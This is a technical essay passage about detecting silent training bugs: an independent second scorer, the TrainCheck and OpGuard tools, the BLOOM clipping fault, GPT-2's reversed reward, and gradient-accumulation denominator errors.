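The policy changes during training and may find outputs that no reference case resembles, so the comparison has to continue after the run starts. If the two scorers disagree on a share d of all outputs, a random sample of n outputs contains at least one disagreement with probability

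1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

For d = 1% and n = 400, this is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%. Other values follow from the same formula:

| Share of outputs on which the scorers disagree | 100 samples | 400 samples | 3,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 33% | 95% |

The formula does not include the size of the whole run, so a random sample of 400 is as informative about ten million outputs as about a hundred thousand. If the scorers agree on every output in the sample, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that they disagree on less than about 0.75% of all outputs.

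Developers can save work by sampling mostly from highly rewarded outputs. Training makes these outputs more common, so wrong answers among them do the most damage. Suppose half of all outputs receive a high reward, and wrong answers with a high reward make up 1% of all outputs. Wrong answers are then 2% of the highly rewarded half, so 200 samples from that half give the same 98% chance of finding one. Developers should still draw some samples from the rest, where a faulty grader may be rejecting correct answers.

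A single disagreement shows a fault only if the two scorers should agree on every output. Correct programs can differ for harmless reasons, as in the MMLU comparison, and the developer then has to detect a rise above the normal rate of disagreement. Suppose the scorers normally disagree on 2% of outputs, and a new fault raises this to 3%. In a sample of 400, the expected number of disagreements rises from 8 to 12, but the count typically varies by about 3 by chance, so a limit of 14 would catch the fault only about one time in three. In a sample of 4,000, the expected number rises from 80 to 120, and the chance variation is about 9, so a limit of 98 would catch the fault about 98% of the time.

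Small biases in a graded score need large samples for the same reason. Let b be the average gap between the two scorers and σ the standard deviation of the gap from output to output, which describes its typical spread. The uncertainty of the average over n outputs, called the standard error, is σ/√n. Suppose the developer sounds an alarm when the average gap exceeds two standard errors. A bias of three standard errors will then set off the alarm about 84% of the time, and reaching that level takes

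n = (3σ/b)²

outputs. With σ = 0.3, a bias of 0.03 takes 900 outputs, a bias of 0.01 takes 8,100, and a bias of 0.003 takes 90,000. A bias one tenth as large needs a sample one hundred times as large.

Both scorers should score the same outputs, so that prompt difficulty affects both equally. If each scorer instead gets its own random sample of n outputs, and about half are correct, each score is 0 or 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(0.5/n). Detecting a bias of 0.03 would then take 5,000 outputs for each scorer, instead of 900 scored by both.

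### Finding out which side is wrong

When scorers disagree about an output, at least one of them is wrong, or the developers never settled what the right score was. The quickest way to find out is usually for a person to read about 20 of the disputed outputs, without seeing which program gave which score, and judge each against the sentence written in step 1. If the sentence does not settle the matter, the developers have to make it more precise.

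Sorting the disagreements by direction is a useful first step. If the training grader accepts answers that the second scorer rejects, the policy may be earning reward without solving the problem. If the training grader rejects answers that the second scorer accepts, the cause may be a new answer format that the training grader cannot parse. But in both cases the error can be in the second scorer, as the asterisks in the sign-language example show.

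Developers will be tempted to adjust the second scorer until it agrees with the training grader. If they do this without judging the outputs themselves, they gradually turn it into a copy of the training grader, and agreement between the two is no longer evidence that the scores are right. Once a person has judged a disputed output, it can be added to the reference cases that the next version of either scorer has to get right.

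For a similar reason, the team needs to set and date the limit in step 5 before the run starts. Once it has paid for three weeks of computing and sees the reward rising, it has a strong motive to call any disagreement harmless.

### Costs and the problem of drift

Storage is usually the smallest burden for text. A run with 1,000 steps and 1,024 answers per step, each 2,000 tokens long, produces about two billion tokens, which take up about 8 gigabytes at four bytes per token. Images, video and long recordings of simulated environments take up far more space, and a developer may have to save only a random sample of them.

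The second scorer can be slow because it needs to score only a sample. If it takes one second per answer, scoring all 1,024,000 answers from this run would take one processor almost 12 days. Scoring 400 answers after every 50 steps would total 8,000 answers and take a little over two hours.

False alarms waste people's time. With a normal disagreement rate of 2% and a limit of 14 in 400, chance alone triggers the alarm in about 3% of checks, so almost half of runs with twenty checks will have at least one false alarm. The developer can set a higher limit and accept that smaller faults will go unnoticed, or respond to an alarm by drawing a second, larger sample before stopping the run.

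Defenders of a single implementation worry most about upkeep, since two programs tend to diverge over time. This is a good argument against maintaining a second full copy of the training pipeline, but a much weaker one against a scorer of perhaps fifty lines that does not need to be fast, run on many processors or compute gradients.

The second scorer also does not need to handle every output. For the mathematics grader, it could score only problems whose solution is a whole number and return "cannot tell" for the rest. The two scorers would then rarely disagree for harmless reasons, such as two ways of writing the same fraction. This reduces coverage, so the second scorer would miss a fault that affects only fractions. It would also miss any error that both scorers share.

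The reference cases also catch most drift before it causes a false alarm. In the earlier example, developers forgot to update an evaluation script to a new answer format. If the reference cases include correct answers in that format, the script scores them all zero before training begins, and the fix takes a few minutes.

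## The case for checking the training process instead of its metrics

Whether developers share code or write a second scorer, they still judge a run by its metrics. Some computer systems researchers think they should check the training process instead. A fault can damage a model for days while the loss, computed correctly, looks normal, and a program that recomputed the loss would only confirm the normal value. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) calls the usual signals coarse and noisy and proposes checking the steps of training directly. For example, a program can check whether copies of the same weights stay equal, or whether an update changes the weights at all.

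### Why a correct metric can miss a fault

A metric compresses the results of millions of operations into one number. The gradient norm, for instance, is the square root of the sum of the gradient's squared entries. If a gradient has a million entries of 0.01 each, its norm is 10. A fault that sets ten of them to zero lowers the norm to 9.99995, and nobody would notice that on a chart where the norm moves by several percent between batches.

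Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, studied 88 silent errors, meaning training faults that cause no crash or error message. They took 70 from bug reports on GitHub, 16 from discussion forums and 2 from industrial reports, and sorted them by where the cause lay:

| Location of the cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The user's own code | 32% |
| The training framework | 32% |
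| Mathematical operations | 12% |
| Hardware and drivers | 12% |
| The compiler | 8% |
| Other | 4% |

In one case, the user's code never reset the gradients between updates, so old gradients kept adding to new ones. In another, it enlarged images to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels instead of 224 × 224. This slowed every step, but loss and accuracy kept changing as they would in a normal run.

The percentages are only a rough guide to how common each cause is. Jiang and colleagues searched for reports with words such as "silent" and kept those that were well documented and had a known cause, so errors that nobody noticed or explained are missing.

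### BLOOM-176B

The best-known case in the study is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights. Hugging Face and its partners trained it in 2022 on 384 GPUs over three and a half months. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* describes the run as relatively smooth and cites the loss curve as evidence.

The model was too large for one GPU, so the developers used tensor parallelism, which splits large layers among several GPUs. Splitting small layers isn't worth the extra communication. Each GPU in a group therefore kept a full copy of the layer-norm weights, which rescale the numbers passing between layers and make up less than 1% of the model. These copies stay equal only if they all receive the same updates.

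The fault was in gradient clipping, which scales the gradient down when its norm exceeds a limit. The code should count a copied layer only once when computing the norm, but it must scale the gradient of every copy. According to slides by Jiang and colleagues, the optimiser skipped the duplicates during scaling, so it clipped only the copy on the first GPU of each group.

Suppose a layer-norm weight is 1 on every GPU, its gradient is 0.8, and clipping should halve the gradient but does so only on the first GPU. After one step of plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01, the weight is 0.996 on the first GPU and 0.992 on the others. The next clipped update can widen the gap.

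The loss looked normal, probably because each GPU kept using the copy it had trained with, and the rest of the model could adapt to the differences. The damage appears when developers merge the pieces into one file, which can hold only one value per weight. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the fault in a small language model, merging raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 training steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

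The BLOOM developers noticed the fault after ten days, while investigating something else. Jiang and colleagues give three different figures for how long the response took. Their introduction gives 12 days to diagnose and resolve the fault, their case study gives nine days after detection to merge the weights and limit the damage, and their slides give four days to diagnose and fix it.

Recomputing the loss independently from the running model's outputs would not have revealed the fault, because the logged loss was correct. But that loss described a model spread over many GPUs, and the developers intended to release a single merged model. The small reproduction also shows that a metric could have revealed the fault, if the developers had regularly merged the weights and measured the merged model's loss.

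### How TrainCheck learns its rules

A training invariant is a rule that should hold at every step of a correct run. For BLOOM, the rule would be that all copies of a layer-norm weight are equal. Writing such rules by hand for every library and kind of model would take too long, so Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a tool that infers them from programs presumed to be correct, such as official tutorials.

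TrainCheck first runs these programs and records their function calls and the changes to the model and the optimiser, along with context such as the step number and the GPU. To save space, it stores each block of weights as a hash, a short number computed from all the values in the block, so equal blocks have equal hashes.

Next, it looks for relations of five general types:

| Type of relation | Example of a rule |
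|---|---|
| Two values stay equal | Copies of a weight match on all GPUs |
| One event contains another | An optimiser step changes the weights |
| Calls occur together and in order | The program resets gradients before it computes new ones |
| An argument is the same, or different, in all calls | Parallel data loaders use different random seeds |
| An output meets a constraint | A function returns as many examples as it received |

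Each new rule in TrainCheck starts as a guess. In the slides' example, the guess is that weights are equal across GPUs, and there are three records from a run on two GPUs. Two are copies of a layer-norm weight with the hash 411977, and the third belongs to a split layer and has the hash 650462. The layer-norm pair fits the guess, but the two pairs that include the split layer do not.

TrainCheck then searches for a precondition, a description that fits every passing pair and no failing one. Here, the two records in each passing pair have the same name and come from the same step but different GPUs, and both are marked as coming from a layer that is not split. The finished rule applies only to such pairs. If TrainCheck finds no precondition, it discards the guess.

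The precondition matters because the rule rarely holds. In the recordings, one pair of weights matched for every 38 that did not, so a tool that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded this one.

Finally, TrainCheck monitors a new run, recording only what the chosen rules need, and reports any broken rule. Jiang and colleagues report that this usually slows training by less than 2%, although their slides say under 11%. The rules can come from recordings of much smaller runs than the one under test. The rule for BLOOM came from a run on two GPUs, and no rule in the evaluation needed more than four GPUs or 100 steps.

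### Results of the tests

Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, 6 from their study and 14 new ones. TrainCheck detected 18 of them, each no more than one training iteration after the fault first took effect. In the BLOOM reproduction, clipping began in the second iteration and TrainCheck reported the diverging weights in the third. Its reports identified the exact cause in 10 cases and came close to it in the other 8.

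For comparison, three kinds of automatic alarm monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient norm. One checked for sudden spikes, another for a curve that failed to improve, and the third for statistical outliers. Together they found 2 of the 20 errors, both in runs where the model had stopped learning entirely.

The gap is large, but the choice of errors favours TrainCheck. Silent errors are those that the usual metrics did not reveal, so a collection of them will contain few that a metric alarm could catch. Each alarm also had one setting for all 20 errors, whereas a developer would tune it to the run. The comparison shows that metrics miss many serious faults, but not what share of all training faults they miss.

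TrainCheck also helped find six previously unknown bugs behind open problem reports for popular libraries. In one case, a model stopped learning after its user adapted the program to several GPUs. The user had given the optimiser the original weights, but a wrapper then replaced them, so the optimiser no longer held the weights that the model used. TrainCheck reported that the update step performed no arithmetic on the model's weights.

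To measure false alarms, the researchers collected 63 programs without known bugs. The false-positive rate stayed below 2% when TrainCheck had learned from five or six similar programs, and below 5% with two or three. The rate can be much higher when TrainCheck learns from a program unlike the one it checks. For the model that stopped learning, TrainCheck used rules from a single, very different program and raised 100 alarms, of which 48 were false. More than half of the false alarms occurred because the model never called a function it had no reason to call. Somebody still has to read such alarms, though they are easy to dismiss as a group.

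TrainCheck also needs examples that use the relevant feature. Only 1 of the 15 available tutorials for DeepSpeed, the library that contained the BLOOM bug, trained a "mixture of experts" model, which passes each token through only some of its parts. With randomly chosen tutorials, TrainCheck would usually have missed a bug in that feature.

### Comparing a suspect run with a reference run

OpGuard, a tool developed jointly by the University of Michigan and ByteDance, helps developers find a fault they already suspect (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It compares the suspect run with a reference run that should perform the same computation, and finds the first place where their numbers differ by even one bit.

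The reference may be an older version of the code, the same code with one option switched off, another framework, or a second run of the same program. OpGuard works in three phases:

1. It runs both programs for a few steps to find operations that they have in common, such as a layer normalisation.
2. It runs them again and records a fingerprint of the numbers going into and out of each of these operations.
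3. It matches the two lists of fingerprints and reports the first mismatch.

Two correct runs can differ in their last digits because computers round after every addition. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. OpGuard therefore fixes the random seeds, the order of the data and the order in which GPUs add up their results. Once these are the same, a mismatch between runs is strong evidence of a fault.

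A training run at ByteDance shows why precise checks of the training process help. After more than 3,000 steps, an alarm on the gradient norm went off, and engineers spent five days trying to solve the problem without success. The cause was a race condition, a fault whose effect depends on which of two operations finishes first, and it corrupted a few rows of one gradient. The loss was above 4. It was identical to that of a correct run at step 3,080 and differed by 0.00001 at step 3,081. With OpGuard, engineers took about 15 minutes to trace the bug to a piece of PyTorch code that had contained it for seven years.

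Zhou and colleagues report that OpGuard led engineers to the faulty operation, or close to it, in all 20 production failures they referred to it. For 11 failures with reliable records, diagnosis by hand had taken between four hours and 14 days, against 5 to 30 minutes with OpGuard. This comparison somewhat overstates the tool's advantage, because the manual times run from the opening of a ticket to a proposed fix, while the OpGuard times are engineers' estimates of how long they spent inspecting and confirming its result. The OpGuard times also exclude rerunning the training, which takes about 1.25 to 1.45 times as long as normal in the tool's usual mode.

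OpGuard also found the first faulty operation in 8 of 10 bugs from open-source projects. In a separate mode that monitors running jobs, it identified 21 machines whose hardware produced wrong numbers despite passing the manufacturers' health checks.

Argonne National Laboratory (2026) uses a simpler test of the same kind for its own version of a training library. Whenever its engineers bring in changes from the original library, which they did 46 times in seven weeks, they run 50 training steps and require the loss, gradient norm and peak memory to match a baseline exactly. Systems researchers call these metrics coarse, but comparing them exactly with a known-good run can detect a difference of 0.00001 that nobody would see on a chart.

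### A reward with the wrong sign

None of these works discusses a reward with a flipped sign, so the rest of this paragraph is an inference from how the tools work. If the grader's sign is flipped, as in the earlier two-answer example, the optimiser still updates the weights, all copies of the weights stay equal, the function calls come in the right order, and the grader returns a number of the right type for every answer. Such a run can therefore satisfy all five types of relation in TrainCheck.

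TrainCheck could still detect a mistake in the objective if it had learned rules from the same program before the mistake, and the mistake broke one of them by removing a function call. But a harmless rewrite that removed the call would break the same rule.

The two errors that TrainCheck missed are consistent with this limit but do not prove it. In one, a library miscalculated the number of training steps and stopped training too early. Each step was correct, so only a comparison with the number the user had asked for would have revealed the mistake. Jiang and colleagues attribute the miss to the fact that TrainCheck does not track ordinary Python numbers. Even if it did, it would need a rule linking the total to the user's request. The other error corrupted a saved copy of the model but did not affect the training itself.

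TrainCheck can still detect some faults in the objective. One of the 18 errors it caught was in a function that prepared images for a model. The function returned only the first example of each batch, so the model trained on a fraction of its data. This error broke a rule because it changed the size of the output, which a flipped sign would not do.

OpGuard could detect the flipped sign if its reference run had the correct one. Zhou and colleagues mention a similar discovery, in which two training frameworks counted different tokens towards the loss. However, in 9 of the 20 production failures, the reference was a second run of the same code. If both runs contain the flipped sign, they will match bit for bit. Engineers also use OpGuard only after something looks wrong and simpler checks have failed, but a flipped reward produces a healthy-looking chart.

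A routine comparison with an older version, like the one at Argonne, would be more likely to catch the mistake, but this depends on which numbers are compared. In the two-answer example with exact gradients, the correct and flipped runs log the same rewards and have equal gradient norms. Only the weight differs, at 0.5 in one run and −0.5 in the other after the first update. With sampled answers, the logged numbers would soon differ too, because the two policies would start to give different answers.

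OpGuard's fingerprints have a related weakness. The tool combines all the numbers in a block with XOR, so changes to the same bit cancel out if they occur in an even number of those numbers. Flipping a number's sign changes one bit, so if a fault flips the signs of all 1,000 numbers in a block of gradients, the fingerprint stays the same. Zhou and colleagues list similar cancellations as a known blind spot. The fault would probably still show up one step later, since adding a gradient to the weights instead of subtracting it changes more than the weights' signs.

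The position of the branch point explains much of the difference between BLOOM and the flipped reward. The BLOOM fault came after the loss, in the code that turned gradients into new weights, where general rules about updates apply. The flipped sign is in the grader, where the right behaviour depends on what the developers want. TrainCheck lets developers add their own relations, so they could use it to check reference cases throughout the run. But a person has to choose those cases, because a tutorial for another task contains no information about which answers these developers prefer.

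## Which objective bugs a shared metric hides and which it shows

A real case of the flipped reward sign in the earlier examples occurred in 2019, when OpenAI researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue stories in a cheerful tone. Other bugs have affected how programs average, scale or report a loss. Developers found some by looking at a shared metric, but at least one remained in the code for years. Whether the metric revealed a bug depended on where the bug was relative to the branch point and whether developers had a second number to compare with the metric.

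### GPT-2 and the reversed reward

The researchers paid people to compare texts. Each labeller read an excerpt from a book with four possible continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. From these choices the researchers trained a reward model, which gives a continuation y of an excerpt x a score r(x, y). They then trained the policy π to maximise

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

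where ρ is the original model and β is a positive number. The second term is the KL penalty. If the policy gives a continuation ten times the probability that the original model gives it, and β is 0.15, the penalty is 0.15 × ln 10, or about 0.35. Labellers judged only the style of the text, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes a bug, introduced in a code refactor, that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Labellers were instructed to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its mood was positive, so the reward model gave such text very low scores. Because training now favoured low scores, the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocent.

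This account leaves out some steps. If both signs in the formula had changed, training would have maximised −r + β log(π/ρ), which rewards low scores but also rewards the policy for moving away from the original model, and that would lead to gibberish. The text stayed natural, so training must have maximised −r − β log(π/ρ), which keeps the penalty. One explanation is that the bug reversed the signs of both R and β, so the penalty changed sign twice. This would fit the paper's remark that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text, because reversing R alone turns the penalty into a bonus.

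An invented example with three possible continuations shows the difference. As long as the penalty works, the best policy gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρe^(r/β), or ρe^(−r/β) if the score is reversed. If the penalty has become a bonus, the best policy always picks the one continuation with the highest sum of score and bonus. With β = 0.5, the results are:

| | Pleasant sentence | Offensive sentence | Gibberish |
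|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the original model | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Score r | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Final share, intended objective | 99.97% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |
| Final share, score reversed, penalty working | 2% | 98% | 0.1% |
| Final share, score and penalty both reversed | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Gibberish wins in the last row even though its score is not the lowest. The original model almost never writes gibberish, so the bonus for writing it is large.

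### What the charts could have shown

The authors do not report what their curves showed. They were asleep during the training run and noticed the problem only after it had finished. The code they released gives some idea of what they could have seen. *Regression Report*, a page of charts comparing that code with a later reproduction, includes charts of a score, a KL value, a total score and the coefficient β.

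Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which describes the reproduction, explains how the terms come together. The code calculates a KL penalty for each token and adds the reward model's score at the last one. A sign can therefore flip in the score alone or in the sum. Suppose the logged score is the reward model's average output, the logged KL is the average of log(π/ρ), and the logged total is the score minus the penalty. The charts would then depend on the position of the flip:

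| Position of the flip | Logged score | Logged KL | Logged total | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rises | Near its target | Rises | Pleasant |
| In the score, before the program logs it | Rises | Near its target | Rises | Offensive |
| In the score, after the program logs it but before it subtracts the penalty | Falls | Near its target | Rises | Offensive |
| In the total, before the program logs it | Falls | Far above its target | Rises | Gibberish |
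| In the update, after the program has logged all three | Falls | Far above its target | Falls | Gibberish |

A KL value far above its target would be hard to miss. In the cheerful-story task, a small program adjusted β after each update to keep the KL value near 10, raising β by up to 2% when the value was too high. Raising β normally strengthens the penalty, but if the penalty has become a bonus, it strengthens the bonus and drives the KL value up further. At 2% per update, β would double every 35 updates, and a run on this task had about 1,950. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* says that a very large KL value usually means a bug or a broken model. In OpenAI's faulty run the text stayed natural, so this warning sign was probably absent.

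Two rows of the table describe runs that end in fluent but offensive text, as OpenAI's did. In one, all three charts look healthy, while in the other the score falls as the total rises, which would have puzzled anyone who looked. OpenAI's published account fits both rows, so it shows that a reversed reward can last through a whole run, but not that the charts hid it.

Charts that look healthy may still have an unusual scale. In the invented example, the logged score rises by 0.30 in the correct run and by 2.63 in the flipped one, because the original model has much more room to get worse than to get better. The faulty run therefore looks more successful. OpenAI normalised the reward model to give the original model's text an average score of zero, so both curves would start at zero.

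The policy's loss would have told the authors little, since this code also rescales the advantages in each batch to an average of zero.

### Labels collected during the run

OpenAI's method included a metric that did not depend on the reward model. In runs where labelling continued during training, the researchers regularly showed labellers two continuations from the original model and two from the current policy, and counted how often the policy's text won. The labellers read the raw outputs, so reversing the reward in the code does not reverse their labels. In the faulty run, the policy's win rate would have fallen from about 50% to almost zero. The researchers do not say whether they collected such labels in that run.

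A program could have used human comparisons between the policy and the original model to stop the run without waking anybody. Suppose it stops training if the policy wins no more than 2 of 20 comparisons. A policy as good as the original model would trigger this rule about once in 5,000 checks, while one that wins only 2% of comparisons would trigger it 99% of the time. Labels typically came back within about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), so the run could have stopped the same night.

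"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" also suggests a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets workers stop a production line when they see a problem. With one, any labeller could have stopped the training run. Labellers don't need a chart to see that every continuation of a harmless excerpt is pornographic.

Labellers had no way to report a problem through the labelling format. The published version asked only for the best of four continuations, so a labeller who found all four unacceptable still had to pick one. The program then used that choice as ordinary training data for the reward model. Careful labelling could even make the problem worse, because a reward model that recognises offensive text more accurately also makes a reversed objective target that text more accurately.

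Letting one person stop a run has a drawback, because labellers often disagree. On the cheerful-story task, two labellers picked the same continuation only 38% of the time, against 25% by chance. One unexpected preference is therefore weak evidence of a bug, but differences in taste would not explain a long series of explicit texts. Letting people stop a run also works only for faults they can recognise by reading a few outputs, which excludes a wrongly averaged loss.

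### Gradient accumulation and the wrong denominator

Developers use gradient accumulation when a batch does not fit in a GPU's memory. The summed gradients of G small batches should give the same update as the full batch, apart from rounding.

For language models it often was not. Daniel and Michael (2024), in *Bugs in LLM Training*, a post by the makers of the training library Unsloth, credit a developer called Zhaofeng with finding the error in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in October 2024. Let S_k be the sum of the losses on all tokens in small batch k, and m_k the number of those tokens. The correct loss divides the total loss by the total number of tokens:

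L = (S₁ + … + S_G) / (m₁ + … + m_G)

The faulty programs averaged each small batch first and then averaged the results:

L′ = (S₁/m₁ + … + S_G/m_G) / G

Suppose one small batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0 and the other has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. The total loss is 20 + 90 = 110, so the correct value is 110/100 = 1.10. The faulty formula gives (2.0 + 1.0)/2 = 1.50.

The gradient is wrong in the same way. The correct formula weights every token by 1/100. The faulty one weights each token in the short batch by 1/20 and each token in the long batch by 1/180, so a token in the short batch influences the update nine times as much as one in the long batch.

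The size of the error follows a simple rule:

L′ − L = −cov(m, S/m) / mean(m)

The covariance, cov, is positive if longer batches tend to have a higher mean loss and negative if they tend to have a lower one. In the example it is −20 and the mean length is 50, so the faulty loss is 0.40 too high. If the 90-token batch had a mean loss of 2.0 and the 10-token batch had 1.0, the correct loss would be 1.90 and the faulty loss would be 1.50, which is too low.

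Daniel and Michael offer a proof that the faulty loss is always higher. But the proof assumes that every text has the same total loss, whatever its length, which gives short texts a higher loss per token. The faulty loss was higher in all of their experiments, which suggests that short texts had a higher loss per token there too.

The formulas agree if all small batches have the same number of tokens. Developers usually train language models first on "packed" text, which they make by joining many documents and cutting the result into pieces of the maximum length, as Hugging Face's guide to the GPT-2 code explains. This limits the damage, so Daniel and Michael's statement that the bug harms everyone's training, including this first stage, is too broad. The bug matters most in later training on separate questions and answers, which vary in length.

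### Comparing two settings that should agree

A developer who watched a single run had little chance of noticing the fault. The program computed the gradient from the same wrongly averaged loss that it logged, so the logged loss could fall smoothly.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) explains how the error got into the Transformers library. For simplicity, the training loop used each model's default loss function. That function received one small batch at a time and averaged the loss over the tokens in it, without information about how many tokens the other small batches contained.

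Developers can use a shared metric to detect a bug in the objective if they know that two runs should give the same number. People found the accumulation bug this way. Daniel and Michael kept the full batch at 16 texts and trained with small batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The five loss curves should have been nearly identical, but the loss was higher in runs that accumulated more small batches.

The comparison did not identify the cause. A popular theory was that rounding errors built up as the program added the gradients, but researchers who added them at higher precision saw the same effect. Daniel and Michael then removed the denominator, so that the program added up the losses on all tokens. The curves coincided, which showed that the fault was in the denominator.

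They also checked that the bug affected the trained weights and not only the log. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. They then measured the distance between these weights and those from a full-batch run, as the square root of the sum of squared differences. Rounding alone accounted for a distance of 0.0068. With the faulty formula, the distance was between 0.0196 and 0.0286 and grew with the number of small batches. These distances show that the bug changed the weights by more than rounding did, but not whether it made the model's answers worse.

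muellerzr (2024), in *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability*, repeated the comparison with a model of 135 million weights. One run processed eight texts at a time and the other accumulated two small batches of four. Their losses were close but not equal. With the corrected denominator, they agreed to about five decimal places.

Training on several GPUs can cause the same error, according to the post. If each GPU averages over its own tokens and the program then averages the GPUs' gradients, the denominator is wrong again, this time per GPU instead of per small batch. Exchanging token counts between GPUs before each update avoids this, though muellerzr found the results extremely close without this step. A developer who compares two accumulation settings on eight GPUs may therefore see curves that match well even though both runs still contain a small error.

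The example code published with the post contains a bug that such a comparison can miss. A language model should learn to predict the next token, so the program has to shift the text by one position to line up each prediction with its target. The function that builds the batches makes this shift, and the loss function then makes it again, so the code trains the model to predict the token after the next one. The ordinary run and the accumulated run both use these functions, so their losses can agree to five decimal places even though both runs train on the wrong target. Nothing in the post suggests that anyone noticed the bug, and muellerzr describes the first loss curve as "fairly smooth".

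A second, independently written program would have caught the wrong denominator if it had divided the total loss by the total number of tokens. In the earlier example, it would have logged 1.10 where the training code logged 1.50. If it had averaged one small batch at a time, like the training code, both would have logged 1.50. To catch the double shift, the second program would have had to prepare its own targets from the saved text.

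### Whether equal weight per text is an error

In *Bugs in LLM Training*, a Hacker News discussion of Daniel and Michael's post, the commenter xcodevn called the old formula "a feature, not a bug". In this view, the old formula weights every text equally, the corrected one weights every token equally, and a developer might reasonably prefer either. Another commenter, oergiR, replied that this is not really a choice, because the corrected formula maximises the probability of the data.

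The reply relies on the standard fact that a language model's log-probability for a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token counts equally. But the corrected formula weights tokens equally only within a single update. It divides by the number of tokens in that update, so a token in an update with 1,000 tokens has ten times the weight of one in an update with 10,000.

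Equal weight per text is also a defensible objective. If a developer cares equally about short and long answers, long ones should not dominate training just because they contain more tokens. But the old formula gives texts equal weight only when each small batch contains a single text. If a 10-token text shares a small batch with a 90-token text, the program averages over all 100 tokens, so the short text gets one ninth the weight of the long one.

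The old formula therefore changed the objective whenever the user changed the size of the small batches, which people usually choose to fit their GPU's memory. Neither commenter's preferred objective depends on that size. A developer who wants to weight each text equally can write a loss that divides by each text's length, and it will give the same result on any GPU.

### Later faults in scaling the loss

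The correction made the training loop more complicated, and new errors followed. In *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer*, the user with the inflated loss was running Transformers 4.46.1, which multiplied the loss by the number of accumulated batches, so the logged value grew accordingly. The inflation disappeared when the user installed the development version of 4.47.

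An error of this size is easy to spot from a single logged value. Suppose the true loss is 1.5, but the program accumulates eight small batches and therefore logs 12. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and guessing among them at random would give a loss of ln 50,257, about 10.8. If a trained model appears to do worse than random guessing, there is probably a fault in its log or its loss function.

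Yet such an error may do little harm to the model. Many developers use an optimiser called Adam, whose update is proportional to

m / (√v + ε)

where m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a very small number. If every gradient is eight times too large, m and √v are both eight times too large and the update hardly changes. Gradient clipping can still cause trouble, because the inflated gradients exceed the limit more often. By contrast, Adam does not correct the wrong denominator of 2021, because that fault changes the relative weights of tokens. So a harmless factor of eight can produce an alarming chart, while a more serious error in the weighting moves the curve only slightly.

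Unsloth users ran into another bug with Transformers 4.57. Unsloth had already scaled the loss for gradient accumulation, and for models such as Qwen3 VL and Gemma 3 the Transformers training loop scaled it again. Either scaling would have been correct on its own. If both had divided by eight, the program would have logged one eighth of the true loss, and a user with no earlier run for comparison might have mistaken this for a good result.

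According to Hugging Face's current manual, *Gradient accumulation*, the denominator leaves out the first token of each text because there is no earlier token from which to predict it. Counting these tokens would give ten texts of 10 tokens each a denominator of 100 for only 90 predictions, making the logged loss 10% too low. The manual also says that a custom loss function should accept the token count as an argument. Otherwise, the training loop divides by the number of small batches, and a loss that averages over each small batch will have the old error again.

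In other cases the logged loss is correct but the gradient is wrong. DeepSpeed's *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation* concerns a loss with two parts, one from a model running inside DeepSpeed's wrapper and one from a direct call to the same model. The library divided only the first part's gradient by the number of accumulated batches. With four batches and a gradient of 1 for each part, the correct gradient is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, but the library calculates 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and the second part's share rises from 50% to 80%. The fault comes after the metric and objective code paths split, on the objective's side. Recomputing the loss would confirm the logged value, so developers would need to compare gradients to find the fault.

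DeepSpeed's *Fix bf16 gradient norm divergence with ZeRO stage 0* corrects a mismatch between the two steps of loss scaling. When training uses low-precision numbers, a program may multiply the loss by a large factor so that small gradients do not round to zero, and later divide the gradients by the same factor. The library skipped the multiplication but still divided by 65,536. The loss value was unaffected, but a gradient norm of 1 would become 0.000015. A chart of the gradient norm after the division would show the error at once to anyone who knew the norm's usual range.

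### An accuracy formula chosen by the loss setting

The Keras accuracy problem described earlier occurred on the metric's side of the branch point. The loss setting made the library score each of ten outputs as a separate yes or no, which made the reported accuracy far too high. The loss and its gradient were still what the user had requested, so the model could learn normally.

Suppose the model always answers yes for exactly one class. A correct answer then gets all ten outputs right. A wrong answer still gets eight right, because only the chosen class and the true class have the wrong value. If a share a of the answers is correct, the reported accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2a:

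| Answers that are correct | Accuracy reported |
|---|---|
| 10% | 82% |
| 40% | 88% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 95% | 99% |

Within this group, a better model still gets a higher number. But the model that answers no to everything scores 90% and ranks above one that is right 40% of the time. A developer who uses this metric to choose a model could keep the useless one, even though the metric's fault did not affect training.

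Two simple checks would reveal the mistake. The first is to look at the reported accuracy before training. An untrained model gives each class a probability of about 10%, so every class is counted as a no and the reported accuracy starts at 90%, when random guessing among ten classes should give about 10%. The second is to recompute accuracy independently, using a short program that compares the most probable class in each saved output with the label and reports the share that match.

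A developer looking only for shared functions might miss this case, because the objective and the metric shared a setting that was enough to select the wrong formula.

### A leaked target and a clipped loss

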